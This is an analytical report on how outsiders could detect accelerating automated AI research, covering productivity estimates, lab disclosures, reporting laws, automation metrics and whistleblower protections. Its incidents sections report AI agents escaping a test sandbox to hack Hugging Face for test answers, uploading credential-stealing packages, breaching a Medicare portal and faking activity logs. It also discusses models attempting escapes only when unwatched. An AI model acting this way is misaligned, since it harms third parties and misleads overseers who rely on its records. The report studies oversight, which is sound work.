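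The calculation assumes that the list of tasks stays the same, but in practice people do more of a kind of work when it takes less effort. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But nobody would have spent four years on those errors, so the fixes were useful to Anthropic but did not give it four years' worth of extra research.

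### How much faster the research has become

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The introduction to Anthropic's article uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline instead, but output had already begun to climb in 2025.

The size of the overstatement is hard to work out. A researcher might have spent half of each week coding, with every finding needing a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought. If coding became instantaneous, the researcher could spend the whole week thinking and produce twice as many findings, with twice as much code. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so either researchers can partly substitute code for other work or much of the extra code has little value.

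In a note METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa used a model to estimate that researchers had become a little more than twice as productive. The estimates ranged from 2.33 to 2.66 times in a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa gives several reasons the true figure might be lower. Claude may use more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function, and some of the new code may be only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. Researchers may also be writing some of it because coding with AI is fun. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions.

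In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The survey was still better than some earlier ones. METR (2026) mentions one with 18 respondents, four of whom thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on the tools around it. METR had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

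Even a reliable productivity figure wouldn't settle whether Anthropic was close to doubling its pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that this would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate. If the gain means that researchers do their work several times faster, Redwood Research guesses that about fivefold would be enough, and it reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eightfold.

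METR reached its November estimate, that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, by measuring progress first and then asking how much of it was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. If METR is roughly right, Anthropic's fortyfold requirement was probably much too high, unless its researchers became several times more productive again between spring and autumn. METR restricted its estimate to well-specified tasks, but news coverage can easily omit this limit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, opens with the simpler claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago.

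Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt, the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed an above-trend score for one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. A few weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

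Both statements could be true. Kavukcuoglu may have meant recursive self-improvement in the weak sense, in which AI helps to build its successor. AI could do much of the work behind each advance without speeding up progress, if advances were also becoming harder to find. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster, if each release is a smaller step. Or the lab's pace may have changed during the autumn. Outsiders have no good way to choose between these explanations, which have very different implications for a software-only explosion.

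### What the companies choose to publish

The disclosures include details that satellite images and job adverts would not reveal. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it restricted its Astra model further, because early evidence suggested dangerous cyber abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of that drop by running other models. A power meter on the building would probably have shown very little change. For anyone designing a pause, this suggests that restricting one model mostly moves research to the others.

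But the company decides when outsiders get this information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published that view sixteen weeks later, on 5 November, even though Anthropic was cooperating.

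Specialists had also misjudged the pace, despite having the earlier disclosures. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The companies also choose the units. In September OpenAI compared its agents with its staff by hours worked, while its November report compares the cost of agents with the cost of labour. Both measures are reasonable, but an analyst needs the same one repeated to see a trend. OpenAI has also used the first measure commercially, quoting the 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, an essay about its business, to illustrate how more capable models make more work worth paying for. A company that sells agents has some reason to publish numbers that make them look productive, and a company worried about regulation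 has some reason to play down how much agents speed up research.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published one measure in common, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first large training run. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record since GPT-3.5. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and noted that labs rarely share such data. A shared measure is an advance, but loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning after that first run, and post-training is where a software loop could produce improvements fastest. A company could therefore publish an accurate loss curve that showed no visible change while its models rapidly became better researchers.

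The subjects companies leave out may matter most. The evidence Anthropic showed METR included forecasts for a future model and the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research. According to Mowshowitz, the parts Anthropic redacted included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders need to judge whether progress will keep accelerating or run into a limit. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could speed up other AI developers. This is a fair concern, and it applies to almost any good evidence about how to automate research.

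METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic now plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company long term, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would know much more than the public and could contradict the company if its figures were wrong. But Anthropic would be granting that access voluntarily, and a competitor could still publish nothing.

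## Which reporting rules exist, and what would the proposed ones reveal?

A company that reports voluntarily can stop at any time, so several governments have made some reporting compulsory. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents in July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and Congress is considering several bills.

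These rules mostly require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and to report certain accidents. Fist and colleagues point out that neither California's law nor New York's requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. A company could probably comply with both without stating how fast its software was improving.

### What developers have to report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new model available to outsiders. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that the two laws also use nearly identical wording to cover internal use. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, it must send officials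 a confidential summary of its assessments of that risk.

New York gives developers less time than California does to report an incident and, unlike California, requires them to register with the state before they develop or operate a large model there. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

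| Rule | In force | Regular oversight | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published framework; confidential summary every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus registration every two years | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks |
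| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Uses California's definition of an incident |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 August 2025 | Risk framework; detailed report when a model goes on the market | "Without undue delay" |

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign and follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to covering the software loop. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. A developer's report on a model must describe how the company has used that model to develop others and outline the techniques it intends to use to improve the model over the next six months, including the use of other AI systems.

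The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary too. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

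### Why internal systems can slip through

Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act call for a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. It could mean hours of use, the number of staff involved or how heavily the company relies on the results. If a model starts as an experiment and gradually takes over more of the research, there might never be an obvious moment when the review is due.

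The quarterly summaries don't have to include the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper find nothing in either law that would let officials check whether a summary is accurate. In their example, a company assesses a system in January and then fine-tunes it every day through February. By March the system's abilities may have changed substantially, but the company needn't disclose this before the next summary if it considers each change too small to matter. In a software-only explosion, many such small improvements could add up very quickly.

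It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act covers internal systems. Pistillo argues that it could, because the Act applies to a developer that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The European Commission's guidelines also give a model used for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But the Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper don't think this exemption should cover a system that speeds up work on the next commercial model.

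The words "in the Union" could be a larger loophole. They clearly cover a developer whose European staff can use the system, but a developer that ran its automated researchers only in American data centres and let only American staff use them would have a better argument that the Act didn't apply. Even where the Act applies, the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market. For a system kept inside the company, officials would mainly receive the risk framework, which describes general procedures, so the developer might not have to answer the Code's questions about automated research for that system.

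Powers to demand more information don't fully solve this. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, the Department of Energy could request code, training data and trained models, but it would first have to find out that a company had something worth requesting.

Kwon and Casper suggest replacing "extensively" with a test of what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or lets it use sensitive infrastructure. Another option is to apply the duties once a system's total inference compute passes a set limit. A compute limit would be easier to check, but it would become less effective as software improves, as training compute thresholds do.

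### Incidents and delays in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds that an internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was mainly responsible. The incident was already under way on 9 July, so at least twelve days passed before OpenAI told the public.

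American law probably didn't oblige OpenAI to report it. The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories, three of which require actual harm. The theft of a model or the loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or injury. A catastrophe counts if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

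Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside the definition. Fist and colleagues write more firmly that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required disclosure. Mission Local reports that a California emergency official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Part of the problem is that a developer has to judge whether an incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe before it knows whether to report, and officials cannot make that judgement themselves without the report.

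OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office, but it was also unclear whether EU law required it to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. Some of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July. LawAI also thinks that if only the internal model had taken part, the duty to report might not have applied.

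OpenAI didn't tell the AI Office about an earlier incident in May, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software library. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. In June another OpenAI agent broke into a non-public Medicare portal run by the Australian government. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government didn't learn of this until September. OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office.

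All of these incidents had victims. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, and someone at RubyGems or Medicare might eventually have done the same. A software feedback loop that worked as its developer intended would have no outside victim and might never cause an incident under any of these definitions. The incident rules are still worth improving, because an escape by a research agent could give outsiders their first hint that the loop had started. But outsiders can't count on an accident, so regular reports are more important for detecting a software explosion.

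Even an honest report can be wrong if it relies on records that agents can alter. Mission Local cites METR's finding that some agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their activity logs.

### What the pending bills would add

*The FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require developers to report loss of control or the theft of a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Large developers would also send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists a public register of developers and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

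The bill would leave officials with much the same blind spot as California's law, because they would receive the company's summary of its own assessment. They might also wait a long time for the first summary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the new office would have 180 days to set up a confidential reporting system, while also writing regulations and arranging to license outside evaluators. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page showed the bill still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

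The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, is narrower but comes closer to covering the software loop. Fist and colleagues quote a provision that would cover an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, developers would have seven days to report to the Department of Commerce, which would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders. The bill went to committee in June and was still pending in August.

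The words "when unprompted" could defeat the purpose of this provision. They fit an AI system that starts improving AI systems on its own initiative, but a company trying to automate its research would tell its agents to do the research. Read literally, the provision might not apply to them. Reporting also depends on whether a model has shown an ability, so a company that had filed one report might have no reason to file another when the pace of its research doubled.

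California may move sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to draft tougher rules after the summer's incidents (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). By early December, he was planning a further order to let agencies prepare for new AI laws before the legislature had passed them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*).

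LawAI has recommended changes to SB 53 that would do more than either federal bill to expose a software explosion. Developers would have to report events that anyone can recognise, such as a model getting around its controls, whether or not harm followed. This duty would cover all of a frontier developer's models, including those below the compute threshold. Large developers would replace their present summaries with quarterly risk reports that specifically covered automated AI research, and they would have 24 hours to tell the state if a risk rose substantially above the level they last reported.

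The 24-hour rule is the most useful part, because a company could otherwise go three months without reporting a change. The rule still depends on the company recognising and admitting the change, so LawAI also proposes letting the state compel records and testimony and examine the systems involved in an incident.

### Fourteen ways to measure automation

A law could also require quantitative reports. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics, in four groups, for tracking how much AI research is automated, how fast AI is improving and whether people can still oversee the work.

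| Group | How companies would collect the data | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Tests of AI systems | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; attempts to sneak sabotage past oversight; tests for misaligned behaviour; gains in compute efficiency |
| Survey | Questions to staff | Use of AI and its effect on productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
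| Operational | Records of daily work | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Organisational | Accounts, staffing and company policies | Number and performance of researchers; division of compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI systems may do without approval |

Several of these metrics would be easy to collect. Companies already track their compute closely and can calculate its share of research spending from their ordinary accounts. Others would need new systems. For example, to measure how often people miss defects in AI-produced work, a company would have to label that work and follow it for months.

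#### Compute used for internal inference

Reports of how a company divides its compute would show how much goes to internal inference. A rise would suggest that the company was running more AI workers, especially if inference for customers hadn't also grown.

But the share of compute used by AI researchers could stay the same while the AI workforce grew. Suppose a company gives them 10% of its compute, and better software then lets each one run on a quarter of what it used before. The company can now run four times as many and still report 10%. The share might also rise because the company lost customers. A company that wanted to report a low figure could classify research agents as "evaluation", because the categories aren't standardised. Officials could also ask for the number of tokens, which would reveal the growth in the first case.

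#### Gains in compute efficiency

This metric measures how much less compute a company needs than a year earlier to reach the same performance. It is the most direct measure of software progress among the fourteen metrics, and a large, sustained rise would be strong evidence that this progress is accelerating. It wouldn't prove that AI caused the acceleration, because training with more compute can also raise the figure.

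Chan and colleagues define the metric as a percentage reduction, which can make a large change look small. A threefold gain in efficiency is a 67% reduction, and a 27-fold gain, which is three times the pace, is a 96% reduction. A year is also too long a reporting period to detect a fast loop. If efficiency improved at a threefold yearly rate for eleven months and then at ten times that pace for one month, the company would report a reduction of about 85%. It would report the same figure after a steady year at 1.75 times the old pace, so officials would need monthly figures to distinguish the two.

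A company could also choose tests that produced the result it wanted. For example, the transformer's gain over one older design was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations but 26-fold at 3×10¹⁶, so a company could play down an advance by measuring it at a small scale.

#### Attempts to subvert research

Companies would count the times an AI system, during real work, tried to sabotage an experiment, hide misbehaviour or manipulate a test. A rise might mean that the systems had become less trustworthy, that the company was running more of them, or that it had become better at detecting such attempts.

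A fall in reports can be just as hard to interpret. If agents attempted subversion in one of every 10,000 tasks and the company's monitoring caught half the attempts, a million tasks would produce 100 attempts and 50 reports. If the company then moved to four million tasks and caught only a tenth of the attempts, there would be 400 attempts but just 40 reports. A company could also lower its count by defining subversion narrowly or monitoring less closely. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, raises the worse possibility that developers might train a model to attempt escapes only when nobody is watching, which from outside would look the same as training it not to try.

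#### Who would collect the numbers

Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, since one can expose the weakness of another. They acknowledge that many of these metrics would rise only after the automation had happened. They also suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect company secrets but could hide a large change at one important company. If five companies of equal size each spent 10% of their compute on internal inference, and one of them went to 50%, the industry figure would rise only to 18%.

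Fist and colleagues want companies to publish much of this information but oppose requiring it by law. They would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave. This would avoid some disputes over secrecy, but the company with the most to hide could refuse to publish the figures that would show a software explosion most directly.

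### Who should see the evidence

Reporting to the public, reporting to officials, audits and resident inspectors differ in how much they reveal and how long they take. The last column of this table assumes AI is improving ten times as fast as before, which is the extreme case. At twice the old pace, each figure would be a fifth as large.

| Method | Who sees the evidence | Likely wait | Progress during the wait, at the old pace |
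|---|---|---|---|
| Public report on release | Everyone | Until release, which may never come | No limit |
| Confidential quarterly report | Officials, in summary | Up to three months | Up to two and a half years |
| Yearly audit | The auditor, in detail | Up to a year | Up to ten years |
| Incident report within 72 hours | Officials | Three days after the developer notices | One month |
| Resident inspector | The inspector, in detail | Perhaps a few days | Perhaps a month or two |

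Any expert can look for mistakes in a public report, and no single official can suppress it. Arnold and Llerena note that after the Hugging Face breach, some of the best questions came from academics and employees of rival companies. But a company will leave its most useful research findings out of anything competitors can read. It can tell officials more in confidence, if they have the expertise to understand the information and some way to check it.

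An outside auditor can do that checking. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, examined Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

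METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could accept that the risk was low without knowing this.

The reason for a low risk rating matters in a software explosion. Good safeguards might keep working for a while as models improved, but a company can't rely on its models' limited abilities when it is working to remove those limits. An official who knew only that the risk was "low" could expect it to stay low for much longer than METR's reasoning would justify.

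But METR published its review about fourteen weeks after the date the assessment covered. That delay may be acceptable at today's pace of AI progress, and it is better than the yearly audits that Illinois will require. It would be too slow for a software-only intelligence explosion that made most of its progress in a few months.

Resident inspectors could get information to the government sooner. Kwon and Casper compare AI companies with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. Fist and colleagues propose that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Department of Commerce that tests AI systems, similarly place staff inside frontier companies to follow major research projects and internal deployments. They also call for CAISI to have a total budget of at least $84 million a year and a direct line to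 a senior official.

An inspector who knew the company's normal pace of work could notice a change without waiting for a formal report. The inspector would still need access to the right meetings and records, and could come to depend on the company's staff to explain them. Anthropic's plan to host outside evaluators long term would test some of this, but only at a company that volunteered.

### Objections to stronger reporting

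The most serious objection to the proposed rules is that detailed evidence about automated research could speed up rivals, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. If every company sent such evidence to one agency, a spy could steal all of it by breaking into that agency.

Fist and colleagues reply that the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand most of the industry's general technical measures, so publishing them would change little. They accept that some breakthroughs should stay private. Kwon and Casper add that regulators already handle valuable secrets in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. The reply works well for figures such as the share of compute spent on internal inference, from which a rival could learn that automation is happening but little about how to achieve it, but less well for the evidence an auditor needs to judge bottlenecks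 or forecasts. Letting inspectors read that evidence on the company's premises is probably safer than having the company send copies to an agency.

Cost is a weaker objection for large developers, because they already produce much of the information for their own use. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice straight after an incident and a full report once the company has dealt with it. They also favour regular reports over ones tied to each release, which can encourage companies to rush their assessments. A badly designed rule could discourage assessment. SB 53 requires developers to summarise whatever assessments they have chosen to conduct, so a company that assesses less has less to report. To avoid this, a law would need to set a minimum standard for the assessments themselves.

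A stricter law could also help the companies already ahead. In August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor their models for serious incidents throughout development. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought this might hinder OpenAI's competitors as well as improve safety. The $500 million revenue test exempts most start-ups from the heavier duties, but not a rival whose revenue has just passed that threshold.

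Governments could also abuse the information, for example by using it to put pressure on companies they dislike. In March 2026 the Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from part of its supply chain after the company refused to let the department use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. LawAI reports that one federal judge found the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while an appeals court upheld the exclusion. A company in a dispute like that has reason to fear giving the same government a detailed account of its research.

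Dividing access would reduce this danger. Independent evaluators could see the detailed evidence, while officials would receive the findings and could ask for more if they gave a reason. The FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general receive reports, so the federal government wouldn't be the only one to know. But each safeguard would add some delay, because an evaluator who saw research speeding up would first have to convince officials who hadn't seen the evidence.

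## Could employees raise the alarm?

Employees of an AI company can tell that its research has sped up without waiting for a quarterly report, because they use the internal models every day, compete with one another for chips, and see results long before the public does. Most researchers could also say from memory how large a job they now hand to AI, which outsiders badly want to know.

Staff could therefore give a warning months before any outside signal appears. But an employee would have to notice the change, work out whether the law protects people who report it, get the report to someone with authority, and be believed.

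### Noticing the change

Even insiders can find acceleration hard to judge. METR found Anthropic's own researchers very uncertain about what the evidence meant.

A company that wanted to hide a feedback loop could also confine it to one small team and leave everyone else with older models. Such secrecy usually slows work down, because people can't find out what their colleagues have learned. AI assistants could reduce the delay by searching restricted files and passing on only what each person needed. The company could move junior engineers to unrelated products instead of laying them off, which would avoid a suspicious wave of departures. It could also use AI systems to monitor staff computers for signs of a leak.

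Automation would probably do more for secrecy than any of these measures, because fewer people would know anything worth leaking. An AI agent doesn't resign or call a journalist, and its developer can read and delete all its records. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about the loop has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in any given month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people reveals it within T months is then 1 − 0.999^(n×T).

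| People who know | Chance of a leak within 3 months | Chance of a leak within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 26% | 70% |
| 20 | 6% | 21% |

A fast, automated loop is easier to hide because it needs fewer people and gives them less time to change their minds about staying quiet. Their decisions wouldn't be independent, since one person's protest can embolden others and a company can pick loyal staff for a sensitive team. But each person left on that team would know a great deal and could copy records of work by thousands of agents.

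A partial remedy would be to regularly report a few figures to all employees, such as the share of compute that goes to research agents. An engineer outside the secret team could then notice a jump, and everyone would notice if the reports stopped.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at AI companies since January 2026. Under *§ 1107.1* (2025), a frontier developer can't punish a "covered employee" for disclosing a violation of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also can't use a contract to prevent the disclosure. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

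Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and a court may have to decide. Reorganisations make it even harder to tell who is covered. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Dividing such work among teams might increase the number of covered employees, though fewer of them would know they were covered.

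Employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover can still report violations of the law, including violations of SB 53, under an older California statute. AI companies often use contractors for safety testing, but neither law covers them. A California Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors from SB 53 among the bill's amendments. SB 53's protections also apply only at companies above the compute threshold. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI.

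The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would have no compute threshold and would protect current staff, former employees and contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. No contract could waive these rights.

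Six senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and it went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that two of the sponsors offered nearly identical provisions in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By August 2026, neither version had become law. If Congress doesn't pass one before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal in the next Congress.

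In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive also protects contractors, former staff, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. It covers reports of breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely to. The EU's AI Office has a channel for such reports, and *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the world's first to specialise in AI. But the protection against retaliation comes from member states' laws, so it might do little for someone fired by an American company in San Francisco.

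| | California SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | "Covered employees"; other employees rely on older law | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff, some colleagues and relatives |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Violations of federal law; security lapses; a poor response to a serious danger | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
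| Whom they can tell | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | The employer, national authorities, EU bodies |
| Does it protect going public? | No | No | Yes, if officials fail to act in time (usually three months) or the danger is imminent |

### Would fast but lawful progress count?

An employee could learn that AI agents now run most of a company's research, that its software is improving at five times last year's pace, and that the company has told nobody, yet none of this would necessarily be illegal.

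It isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53 either, at least not by itself. The definition in California Labor Code *§ 1107* (2025) requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An employee might argue that agents were training their successors faster than anyone could check them, so the company could soon lose control. That argument is reasonable, but few people would want to risk their career on a court finding the danger "specific".

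The definition covers the danger of concentrated power even less well. LawAI notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks that a person tells the model to carry out. An employee who discovered that executives were secretly building the ability to hack governments could report a crime if one had occurred, but perhaps could not report the ability alone.

Employees could more easily report broken promises. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If a company promised to assess every model before heavy internal use but skipped an assessment because the next model was already finished, any employee could report the violation. Employees would have less to report if the framework were vaguer.

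The federal bill would fit this case better because it covers national security and sets no minimum number of deaths. Federal law already protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger", and Sayidali and colleagues write that courts haven't required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking. But Gitau and colleagues want to delete the bill's wording about a company's failure to "appropriately respond". Otherwise, an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate, and a company could cite almost any response in its defence.

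In all three systems, the simplest solution is probably to require the company to report the acceleration itself. Concealing it would then be a violation, and existing whistleblower law would protect many of the people who exposed it.

### The price of speaking

Even a protected employee could lose a lot of money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down only after press coverage. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity. The federal bill would award double back pay to a victim of retaliation, but it doesn't mention equity, and courts disagree about whether shares an employee hasn't yet earned should count as back pay.

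Staff on work visas could lose the right to live in the United States along with their jobs. Gitau and colleagues propose letting them stay and work while a complaint is pending.

Confidentiality agreements can silence employees even when a court wouldn't enforce them, because employees may not know that or may not want to test it in court. American securities regulators addressed this by banning agreements that impede reports to them, even if no one has tried to report. Gitau and colleagues recommend the same rule for AI. They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for retaliation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $5 million, compared with the $10,000 maximum that California's Labor Commissioner can impose.

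### What employees did in 2026

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several rival AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". It asked for government help in building tools to "pace" automated AI development, and warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

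An unofficial copy of that day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, and the total later passed 1,300. Signing didn't necessarily mean defying an employer, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Fist and colleagues observe that the letter doesn't specifically justify its claims about how close full automation is or how dangerous it would be. Officials learned from the letter that many insiders were worried, but it contained nothing they could investigate.

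Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged both companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

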